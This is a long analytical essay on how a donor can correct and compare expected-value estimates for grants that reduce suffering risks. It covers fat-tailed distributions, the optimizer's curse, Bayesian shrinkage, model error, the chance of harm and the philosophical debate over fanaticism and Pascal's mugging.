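Baumann mentions six orders of magnitude as a reason to doubt that future suffering is unusually concentrated. But if that is a 95% range, σ is 13.8 ÷ 3.92, or about 3.5, and the worst 1% of futures account for 88% of expected suffering, far more than his wording suggests. Even with a range of about four orders of magnitude (σ = 2.33), the worst 1% account for half.

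Other readings of Baumann's estimate avoid this result. He may have meant that six orders of magnitude cover nearly all of the probability, rather than 95% of it. If they cover 99.9%, σ is about 2.1 and the share is 41%. He also says only that the span may not be larger than six orders of magnitude, and a 95% range of three would reduce the share to 29%.

An upper limit on suffering would make an even bigger difference. With σ at 3.5, half of expected suffering comes from the worst 0.02% of futures, each at least 200,000 times as bad as the median. If suffering were capped at the top of the 95% range, which is only 1,000 times the median, and the futures beyond that point were all exactly that bad, the worst 1% would account for 18% of expected suffering instead of 88%. So a donor who hears "six orders of magnitude" should ask whether the adviser means a likely range or a hard limit. A hard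 limit makes Baumann's balanced conclusion easy to defend. Without one, the range would have to be much narrower to support it.

### Vinding's reply

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding points out that even if the worst futures account for a large share of future suffering, that share can be spread across a wide range of futures. In the United States in 2019, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of all income, and the top 20% received half. Wealth was more concentrated. In 2007, the richest 1% owned 35% of it, the next 4% owned 27%, and the bottom 60% owned less than 5%. If future suffering followed this pattern, it would make sense to ignore the mildest futures, but not everything outside the worst 1%.

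The strength of this point depends on σ. The wealth figures closely match a lognormal distribution with σ at about 1.9, where the worst 1% of outcomes account for roughly a third of the total. If σ is 3.5, the wealth figures are a poor guide.

Even then, Vinding argues, the worst 1% of futures may be very different from one another, just as the richest 1% of Americans are over three million people who made their money in many industries. Word frequencies are an extreme case of concentration. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, only 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half of the text. But trying to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would hardly be a narrow focus. The comparison is only suggestive, because the number of sources depends on how finely one divides them, and wartime threats, for example, could count as one source or as fifty.

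Finally, broad work can prevent more suffering even if the tail is fat, because some measures help against many sources of suffering and each source may offer some low-cost ways to reduce it. In an invented example, a narrow programme removes 1% of the suffering in the worst 1% of futures and none elsewhere, while a broad programme at the same cost removes 0.1% in those futures and 5% in all the others.

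- If the worst 1% of futures account for 88% of expected suffering, the narrow programme prevents 0.88% of the total and the broad one 0.69%.
- If they account for 37%, the narrow programme prevents 0.37% and the broad one 3.2%.

The narrow programme prevents more suffering than the other only in the first case, and only if it works against everything in the worst 1%. If it deals with a single scenario that makes up a tenth of that suffering, it prevents 0.088% of the total, which is less than the other programme prevents in either case. Choosing between them therefore requires an estimate of what each would achieve, not just the share. Baumann makes the related point that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there.

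Vinding also doubts that anyone knows which scenarios are the worst. A choice based on speculation will probably be wrong, and the worst source of suffering may be one that nobody has thought of. Treating a plausible assumption as certain also leads people towards narrow work. Baumann credits Vinding with observing that someone can accept the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis and still prefer robust strategies for this reason.

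### When there is no average

The calculations so far assume that expected suffering is a finite number. That can fail if the tail follows a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding an amount x falls in proportion to x^−α. The smaller the index α, the fatter the tail. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give the share of the top fraction q as

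q^((α − 1) ÷ α)

The worst 1% of outcomes account for 10% of the total if α is 2, 22% if it is 1.5 and 66% if it is 1.1. Uncertainty about α raises the expected share. If 1.2 and 1.8 seem equally likely, and the average outcome is the same under both, the expected share is at least 30%, compared with 22% if α is known to be 1.5.

Past cases tend to make the tail look thinner than it is. Taleb and Douady simulated samples of 1,000 cases with α at 1.1. The top 1% made up 41% of the total on average, well below the true 66%, because the largest cases rarely turn up in a sample. A list of past catastrophes could likewise lead a donor to underestimate how much the worst outcomes contribute to the total. A list of s-risk scenarios might lead the donor to overestimate it, since the people who write such lists look for terrible outcomes.

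If α is exactly 1, a tenfold increase in suffering comes with a tenfold fall in probability, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to expected suffering. If α is below 1, each order of magnitude adds more than the one before. In both cases, expected suffering is infinite if there is no upper limit, so the share from the worst 1% of outcomes is undefined.

*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that the real future may have a tail like this. The paper considers a time so distant that we now have almost no evidence about what happens after it. By then, life may have spread to many clusters that the expansion of the universe keeps apart, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total value of the future depends on how many years the clusters last in total and on whether life in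 them is good or bad on average.

In Wilkinson's 2022 working paper of the same name, if clusters appear and die out at equal rates, large totals v have a probability density proportional to 1 ÷ (|v|√|v|), which corresponds to an α of one half. The good futures add up to positive infinity and the bad ones to negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined. For a donor who counts only suffering, the expected value would be infinite.

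Wilkinson argues that nobody knows whether growth must eventually stop, or whether some physical event could destroy all the clusters at once, so neither objection rules out the model. If the model has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, however sensible the other models are. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options, not even saving a child's life and doing nothing.

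Wilkinson's remedy is to compare two options percentile by percentile, leave out an equal share of probability at each end, and take the limit of the average difference as those shares shrink to zero. This restores the obvious answer about the child. But it also implies that any increase in the chance that the far future is good, however slight, beats any finite benefit today. If the donor accepted the model, and grant B made bad futures less likely by the same fraction regardless of their size, grant B would beat grant A whether that fraction was one in a billion or one in 10^30. The adviser's estimates would no longer affect the decision, which would depend on a period about which, by Wilkinson's definition, there is almost no evidence.

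Wilkinson also discusses counting extreme outcomes at less than their full size, which makes the averages finite again, but prefers to avoid it. Someone who is certain that suffering has an upper limit doesn't need either remedy, but their estimate will depend heavily on where the limit is. If α is one half, for example, a limit 100 times higher makes expected suffering about ten times larger.

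## Correcting an estimate and working out what a grant changes

However much suffering the worst futures hold, a donor can only pay to reduce it. The number a donor needs is therefore

change per dollar = (expected suffering without the grant − expected suffering with it) ÷ cost of the grant

A grant can do more good against a less likely s-risk if it reduces that risk by a large enough proportion. Suppose one s-risk has a 10% probability, and a grant would cut that probability by one part in a billion. Another, equally bad, has a 0.1% probability, but a grant of the same size would cut it by one part in a million. The money would do ten times as much good against the less likely s-risk.

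"Without the grant" means the world as other people, including future generations, would shape it. Baumann points out that if future generations will work on s-risks, the cause is less neglected than it looks today. If somebody else would have done the same research in 2050, the only benefit of a grant is that the research gets done sooner.

Grant A prevents 1 unit of suffering per dollar, and the first adviser estimates that grant B prevents 1,000. Before comparing them, the donor has to allow for flaws in the adviser's argument, the tendency of rough estimates to rank highest by luck, exaggerated stakes, and the chance that the research does harm.

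### Errors in the argument

When an expert calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A is the argument's being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

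where the vertical bar means "given". In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the disaster is still unlikely, again one in a thousand. The last term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the calculated one. Nearly all the danger lies in the case where the expert made a mistake, and no refinement of the original calculation can remove it.

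One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and a paper can be flawed without being retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient.

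Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a certain planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. It relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to observe the opposite. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

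Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations separately. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. An estimate of an s-risk is probably weakest in its theory (whether a digital mind can suffer at all) and its model (how civilisations spread), since the calculation often just multiplies three numbers.

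This correction matters most to sceptics. Suppose someone argues that digital minds can't suffer and nobody will ever settle space, and concludes that the chance of an s-risk is one in a trillion. A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of an s-risk if the argument is wrong, should put the probability at about one in a thousand.

Doubt about the adviser's argument changes the 1% estimate much less. If the donor thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and is sure that there will be no s-risk if it is unsound, the probability falls to 0.5%. Doubts about an argument can raise a tiny probability by many orders of magnitude, but they lower a moderate one only in proportion to the doubt.

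Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reason that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. The same argument limits how far the formula can support grant B. If the adviser's reasoning about the research is wrong, the grant's true effect could be larger than one part in a billion, or smaller, or harmful. Model error therefore widens the range for the grant's effect without pushing it upwards.

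### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

A donor who compares many grants and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect occurs even if no one is biased. For example, if three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85.

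The curse also favours uncertain options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal demonstrates this with simulated charities whose true effects varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with estimation errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200, but the two groups were equally effective on average. Over 10,000 runs, choosing the charity with the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative one 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

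Comparing causes without numbers runs into the same problem. Coverage Critic (2019) notes that informal comparisons of funding opportunities also combine uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. A gut feeling about which cause matters most has errors too, and the donor can't see how large they are.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a prior, which is a view of how good such projects usually are, and to move from it towards the new estimate only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate gets the weight

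weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

and the prior gets the rest. In titotal's simulation the weight is 0.8 for a grounded charity and 0.2 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to draw level. With this correction, the donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and saved more lives than with any of the cruder strategies. What counts is the ratio of the two spreads. If speculative charities also varied four times as much in their true effects, they would deserve the same weight as grounded ones.

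Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the idea to philanthropy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. Karnofsky thinks that donors should judge charities the same way, and that many instead rank them by estimated value alone, however rough the estimate.

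Karnofsky especially criticizes ad hoc discounts, as when someone says, "Suppose there's a 99.99% chance that I'm wrong; the expected value is still enormous." Such a discount isn't based on how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. In his example, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X has an error with a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so making a Pascal's mugger's promise larger reduces its adjusted value.

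### Shrinking the estimate for grant B

The donor can do the same calculation with orders of magnitude. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the donor's prior is that grants such as B are typically about as good as grant A, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Grant B then has roughly a two-thirds chance of doing between a tenth and ten times as much good as grant A.

The adviser's estimate of 1,000 times is three orders of magnitude above that. Its 95% range was 10.2 orders of magnitude wide, so its standard deviation is 10.2 ÷ 3.92, or 2.6 orders. The calculation is

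weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 2.6²) ≈ 0.13

adjusted estimate = 0.13 × 3 ≈ 0.39 orders of magnitude

and 10^0.39 is about 2.4. The median for grant B has fallen from 1,000 times the value of grant A to 2.4 times. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.93 orders, which puts the mean at about 25 times. Before the adjustment, the mean was 60 billion.

Half of that mean comes from a 1.6% chance that grant B is more than about 250 times as good as grant A. This outcome is much more likely than the one-in-a-billion cases that dominated the adviser's original figures, but the donor would still be paying mostly for an unlikely success.

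If the adviser had estimated a million times instead of 1,000, with the same error, the adjusted median would be only 5.9. Unlike in Karnofsky's example, larger claims still raise the result here, because the error doesn't grow with the claim. If another adviser, working separately and with the same accuracy, also estimated 1,000 times, the median would rise to 4.8. But the donor's second adviser expected grant B to prevent only 1,000 units in total, or 0.001 units per dollar, a thousandth of what grant A achieves. If that estimate is independent and equally rough, the two estimates cancel out and the median returns to 1.

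### How much depends on the prior

The donor chose a spread of one order of magnitude, and other choices would have given very different answers.

| Standard deviation of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Weight on the adviser's estimate | Median, relative to grant A | Mean, relative to grant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 13% | 2.4 | 25 |
| 2 | 37% | 13 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 57% | 52 | 1.4 million |

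No data show which row is right, because nobody has measured how much suffering a grant on s-risks prevented. Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to choose a prior for charities in general. A website that rates beers can use its average rating as a prior, but a charity has no obvious comparison class. One could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody knows the average for any of them. He concludes that donors should usually rely on judgement and treat the formula as an illustration of why rough estimates deserve little weight. The lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) also accept that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse, but question where the probability distributions would come from.

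The position of the prior matters as much as its width. "About as good as grant A" meant that the medians were equal. Because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, that prior gave grant B a mean value 14 times that of grant A before the adviser's report, which raised it only to 25 times. "Equally good" can just as naturally mean that the *means* are equal, and a donor who starts from that prior ends up with a mean of 2.4 times grant A's.

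The shape of the prior's tails is also disputed. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but denied that the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging is normal or lognormal. Karnofsky replied that a lognormal prior was more reasonable in such cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on it.

For a donor who goes by the mean, they do depend on it. Suppose the donor is 99% sure that the prior's standard deviation is one order of magnitude but allows a 1% chance that it is three. The median for grant B stays at about 2.4, but the mean jumps from 25 to about 14,000. So Bayesian adjustment reliably lowers the typical result, but it lowers the expected value only if the donor is nearly certain that grants of extreme value don't exist. People who think that a few interventions are thousands of times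 better than the rest, as many advocates of work on the far future do, have no reason to accept that certainty.

The donor can say which row of the table seems most plausible and why, then check whether using the next row would change the decision. A sceptical donor can reasonably use 25 as a working figure, although it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

### Three mistakes about the stakes

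An estimate can also be too high because of identifiable errors in its inputs. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds three errors that inflate estimates of the value of preventing human extinction. His models leave out catastrophes short of extinction, so someone concerned with suffering has to check separately whether each error affects their own estimates.

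**Treating a recurring risk as a one-time risk.** Nick Bostrom argued that if the future could hold 10^16 lives, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this is the total risk over the whole future, which lasts a billion years in Bostrom's scenario. For humanity to have even a one-millionth of a percent chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. Bostrom's reduction therefore requires keeping the risk far lower than that for ten million centuries, which nobody knows how to do.

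A companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, works out what happens if people can lower the risk of extinction only in their own century. In its simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v. The benefit can't exceed the value of one century, however long the future might be, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next century.

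The same reasoning applies to suffering. If a civilisation never dies out but has a 1% chance each century of sliding into permanent, vast suffering, preventing the slide this century delays it by about 100 centuries on average. A grant that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f has an f × 1% chance of causing that delay, so it prevents f centuries of suffering in expectation, regardless of the length of the future.

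The grant can achieve far more if this century is decisive. If the civilisation would be safe for good after surviving this century, and the bad state would otherwise last ten million centuries, the same grant saves 100,000 × f centuries. The corresponding idea for extinction is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *High risk, low reward* argues that this hypothesis lacks good support. But a donor who gives the s-risk version a 1% chance still gets about 1,000 × f centuries, so the cap holds only for someone who is nearly sure that this century isn't decisive. The donor should ask the adviser which of these models was used to reach the figure of one part in a billion.

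**Ignoring other risks.** Averting one catastrophe is worth less if another will probably follow. One model in a well-known estimate put the cost of a 250-billion-dollar programme against biological catastrophes at between 18 and 50 dollars per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this cost assuming a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and gets between 7,100 and 20,000 dollars. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is between 35,000 and 100,000 dollars. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about 100 dollars.

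This correction applies only partly to suffering. Extinction would normally end an s-risk too. If a terrible civilisation faced a 20% risk of extinction per century, it would last only about four more centuries on average, so anyone who expects early extinction should expect less astronomical suffering. But a civilisation under permanent, rigid control might be far more stable than today's, and an AI system that wiped out humans could go on causing suffering without them. Also, preventing one extinction catastrophe does less good if another soon follows, whereas if two sources of suffering simply add up, removing one helps by the same amount whether or not the other remains.

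**Counting the minds that could exist instead of those that probably will.** Estimates of the future population often assume that people will fill the available space. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. William MacAskill's illustration, in which ten billion people live on Earth for 500 million years, has 50 million billion future people. Thorstad also slows a model of space settlement by having colonists spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving to the next. For work on extinction to remain the better use of money, the annual risk of extinction then has to be about nine times lower than the original model required.

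The question also applies to s-risks, but the numbers can't be reused, because falling human birth rates don't limit how many digital workers a company runs or how many animals a farmer breeds. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his projections for a similar reason, and remarks that a digital population designed to expand might come much closer to its maximum size than humans would.

The donor should correct errors of this kind in the adviser's estimate before shrinking it. Suppose they inflated the estimate by a factor of 100, so that the corrected figure is 10 times grant A instead of 1,000. After shrinkage, the mean is about 14, down from 25. Dividing 25 by 100 instead would give 0.25 and reverse the decision, but it would penalise grant B twice, because the shrinkage already allowed for the likelihood that the estimate was far too high. Similarly, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit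 of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment with surprisingly good results, and titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake.

### One person's share of a large future

The adviser treated the size of the future and the effect of the grant as separate questions. But if later people make their own decisions, each person has less influence over a larger future. Baumann discusses this as an objection to longtermism.

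In the donor's case, full dilution would mean that whenever the suffering at stake is ten times larger, the research cuts the risk by a tenth as much. The size of the future then makes no difference to the estimate. The median stays at 1,000 because the adviser's middle guesses haven't changed, but the range narrows from 10.2 orders of magnitude to 6.3, and the mean before shrinkage drops from 60 billion to about 1 million. Yet the final figure for grant B, the mean after shrinkage, rises from 25 to 46, because a narrower estimate gets more weight against the prior. Dilution is therefore a strong argument against counting on gigantic futures, but it gives no reason to reject a modest estimate that already allows for it.

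The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more general version as an answer to Pascal's mugging. Very few people in an enormous population can be in a position to decide everyone else's fate, so the chance that any particular person is in that position should fall as the population grows. The chance of being able to help N people is then roughly k ÷ N for some constant k, and the expected number helped stays at roughly k however large N gets. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that someone who applies this penalty strictly could never come to believe they had a chance to help an enormous number of people, however strong the evidence.

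Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by another route in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016). Advanced civilisations might run many simulations of planets at about our stage of development. If so, most of the beings who have exactly our experiences and make our decisions may live in simulations, and most simulations are probably short. When all these copies decide to help animals now, the good is repeated in every simulation detailed enough to include the animals. When they all decide to improve the far future, it makes a difference only on the real planets, because the simulated ones have no far future. Tomasik's formula is

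value of far-future work ÷ value of short-term work = T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

T is how much more intense and controllable future experiences are than present ones, and D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. E/N is the amount of sentience on Earth in the near term divided by the amount in an average civilisation's future. F is the share of future sentience that consists of simulations of planets like ours.

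Tomasik's rough guesses are 10^4 for T, 10^-3 for D and 10^-6 for F, while E/N may be below 10^-30. Without simulations, far-future work would be at least 10^31 times as valuable as short-term work. With simulations, it would be about 10^7 times as valuable. A larger future can't raise this ratio further, because E/N is negligible compared with F.

The argument works even if simulations of this kind are fairly unlikely. At a 1% probability, the ratio would be very roughly 10^9. But the donor has to count the effects of all the copies' decisions together. A donor who identifies with only one copy can reply that they might be on a real planet in a universe without such simulations, and that this chance alone makes the far future dominate. Others will doubt that simulated beings are conscious, or suspect that F is close to zero.

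Tomasik takes the result as a reason for modesty, not for favoring short-term work, which is still worse by a factor of ten million on his figures. The adviser's figure of 1,000 is well below that ceiling, so the argument gives no reason to lower it, but it does count against the unadjusted mean of 60 billion.

### Whether the grant helps or harms

Grant B's research on s-risks could also make them worse, for example by drawing attention to threats that nobody had thought of making, or by speeding up the creation of digital minds that have no protection. The figure of 25 leaves out this possibility because the prior and the estimate were both lognormal, and a lognormal quantity is never negative.

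It can be uncertain whether even keeping humanity alive would increase or reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* argues that people who discuss s-risks usually consider only the suffering that humans might cause. Other civilisations might also cause s-risks, and humans who settled space could prevent some of these by getting there first or by influencing those civilisations. The distribution of humanity's possible effects on suffering would then have two tails, one for suffering caused and one for suffering prevented.

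The argument starts from a simple model in which N civilisations cause a total amount of suffering S. If nothing sets humanity apart, its expected contribution is S ÷ N. Individual civilisations could differ widely from that average, just as the average person adds to animal suffering by eating meat while some people prevent a great deal of it through advocacy. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects the distribution to be lopsided, with more suffering caused than prevented.

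The size of the imbalance depends on whether other civilisations will also settle the space humans could reach. The article quotes estimates by Lukas Finnveden, who uses the self-indication assumption, a contested rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. He estimates that other civilisations would already have taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time Earth's descendants arrived. If humans stayed away, other civilisations would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5%, and the other 30% or so would stay empty.

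These figures allow a test. Let h be the suffering that humans would cause in each region they settled, and a the suffering that the other civilisations would cause there. On average, human settlement changes the suffering per region by

h − 0.7 × a

so it reduces suffering only if humans cause less than 70% as much as the others would. If humanity is just an average civilisation, settling space adds to the total. If humans are alone, nobody else's suffering is there to prevent and the whole of h is added, apart from more speculative ways of reducing suffering elsewhere. The tail of prevented suffering is therefore real only if humans have neighbours, get to some places before them, and treat other beings distinctly better than they would. There is no evidence on the last point, since nobody has ever observed another civilisation.

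Even so, the formula is useful for choosing grants. Lowering h reduces suffering whatever a is, as long as humans settle some space. Raising the chance that humans settle any space could increase or reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering therefore recommends work on human values and cooperation, and is wary of pushing for colonization. If grant B's research mostly improves how future people treat digital minds, uncertainty about aliens has little effect on whether the grant reduces or increases suffering. If the research also makes human expansion more likely, the donor has to consider both effects.

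Suppose the donor settles on a 55% chance that the research helps and a 45% chance that it does equally large harm. The harm cancels most of the good:

0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

A tenth of 25 is 2.5, so grant B is now estimated to prevent about 2.5 times as much suffering per dollar as grant A, down from the adviser's original 1,000 times.

This ratio is close enough to 1 for small changes to matter. For his own work on the far future, Tomasik suggests a 53% chance of helping, which would make grant B worth 1.5 times grant A. At 52% the grants are worth the same, and nobody can tell 52% from 55% by introspection. The assumption that the research does as much harm when it backfires as good when it works matters even more. If the harm is twice as large, the expected effect is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, and the donor would be paying to increase expected suffering. The prior still matters too. If the donor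 had started from equal means, grant B would have been worth 2.4 times grant A before this step and only about a quarter of grant A after it.

Grant B's expected value is 2.5 times grant A's, but on these figures it has a 45% chance of doing harm and only about a 36% chance of beating grant A. Grant A deserves the same scrutiny, though its evidence is good. If there were a 25% chance that the animal welfare work did as much harm as it was meant to do good, grant A's expected value would halve and the ratio would go back up to 5.

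The 45% is invented, like the other numbers. A donor who can't justify any particular chance of harm has a different problem and can't solve it with more multiplication.

### Signs of a skipped step

Most estimates that reach a donor have been through only some of these corrections. Several signs are visible without redoing the arithmetic:

- The estimate gives the probability and size of an s-risk but no figure for what the grant changes, or it gives that figure without saying whether the cut is relative or absolute. With a 1% risk, confusing the two makes a hundredfold difference.
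- Someone rests a probability below about one in a million on a single argument and doesn't mention the chance that the argument is wrong.
- The highest-ranked grant is also the one with the weakest evidence, and its figure is the same as it was before anyone compared it with the others.
- The adviser has multiplied by a round number such as 10% "to be conservative", and would have used the same number for an estimate ten times as rough.
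- The number of future minds comes from physics alone, such as the energy output of stars, with no account of who would create them or why.
- The benefit lasts for the whole future although the grant pays for a few years of work, and nobody has said what would stop a later generation from undoing it.
- Doubling the size of the future doubles the value of the grant.
- The worst result that the estimate allows for is that the money achieves nothing.

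## Deciding whether very small probabilities should count

The donor's corrected estimate puts grant B at about 2.5 times the value of grant A. A donor could accept that figure and still refuse to act on it. Grant B's research will almost certainly change nothing, and its estimated value is higher only because the calculation multiplies a tiny chance of success by a vast amount of suffering. Philosophers call accepting such trades, however small the chance, "fanaticism", and they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

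### Pascal's mugging

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to come back tomorrow with an infinite amount of money. The promise is absurd, but if there is any chance that it is true, the expected gain from paying is infinite. The argument also works with finite amounts. If you think there is one chance in 10^15 that the stranger will pay up, a promise of 10^18 dollars is worth 1,000 dollars in expectation, and if you lower the probability, the stranger can raise the promise. A threat to torture 10^18 people would work the same way.

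Hanson and Karnofsky answer the mugger by making the chance, or the weight it gets, shrink as the promise grows. But suppose that in some case it doesn't shrink: the stakes really are vast, and the small probability is the right one. The charge of fanaticism concerns those cases. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it exactly. Fanaticism is the view that for every probability ε above zero, however tiny, and every finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that

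a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

On this definition, a donor could accept fanaticism and still think that 10^20 units are too few to justify taking a 10^-11 chance. A donor could also reject fanaticism and still fund grant B, by setting a probability cutoff below 10^-11.

### The chance of the s-risk and the chance of mattering

The adviser's estimate contains two very different probabilities: the 1% chance of the s-risk, and the chance that the grant decides the matter, which is 0.01 × 10^-9 = 10^-11, or one in 100 billion. Leaving out all other suffering, the donor's choice looks like this:

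| | No s-risk, whatever the donor does | An s-risk, whatever the donor does | An s-risk that only grant B would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 99% | just under 1% | 10^-11 |
| Suffering if the donor funds grant A | 0 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Suffering if the donor funds grant B | 10^6 | 10^20 + 10^6 | 10^6 |

The charge of fanaticism concerns the last column. It seems fanatical to give up a million units of prevented suffering for a one-in-100-billion chance of making any difference. Few people would say the same about taking a 1% chance of catastrophe seriously.

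Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes two kinds of gamble. Philosophers usually discuss a choice between a sure thing and a tiny chance of a prize that nobody would otherwise get. In most real choices, the great or terrible outcome has a moderate probability whatever one does, and the choice changes that probability only slightly. Here the chance of an s-risk is about 1% with or without the grant, and the grant makes only a tiny difference to that chance. Tarsney expects people who dislike the first kind of gamble to dislike the second as well, but a rule that forbids one doesn't always forbid the other.

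### The chain of small trade-offs

Wilkinson begins with a choice called Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would spend it on bednets and prevent one death from malaria for certain. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested for use in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever, and there is a minuscule chance that your donation would make this happen. Under expected value theory, funding the research is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

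Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but gives the intuition little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These errors are a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but not a reason to believe fanaticism. Wilkinson offers four arguments for fanaticism, none of which assumes expected value theory. All four treat the value of a world as the sum of the value in it.

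The simplest argument is a chain of small trade-offs, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%, so each one looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

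Two premises together imply fanaticism. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight loss of probability. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas therefore argue that every theory of risky choice is reckless (their word for fanatical), timid (it denies the premise about prizes) or non-transitive. They find all three options unpalatable and don't settle on one.

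Beckstead and Thomas also consider the same trilemma for years of suffering. A reckless person would accept the certainty of many years of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger number. A timid person would at some point turn down a deal that offered vastly less suffering at a slightly higher probability. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to defend here, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many. Rejecting fanaticism is therefore harder to justify for a donor who cares mainly about suffering than for one who cares mainly about happiness.

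But the chain supports grant B less than it seems to. Going from certainty to 10^-11 in steps of 0.1% takes about 25,300 swaps, while the suffering at stake rises only from 10^6 to 10^20 units, or about 0.13% per swap. A 0.13% gain for a 0.1% loss is nothing like the devil's offer, and a slightly cautious person could decline it. The chain shows that some amount of suffering is large enough to justify acting on a 10^-11 chance. To conclude that 10^20 units are enough, the donor needs something close to expected value theory.

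### Tiny differences in probability

Wilkinson's next argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose a donor thinks that a 10^-11 chance of saving people, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The donor must still decide whether the same chance of saving enough people would be better than saving one person for certain.

If the donor says yes, we can multiply the number of people each option could save by 1,000. The sure option now saves 1,000 people, and the gamble could save 1,000 times as many as before, with the same probability. The two choices differ only in scale, yet the donor's verdict has flipped. This violates scale independence, the principle that multiplying every outcome by the same number shouldn't change the ranking.

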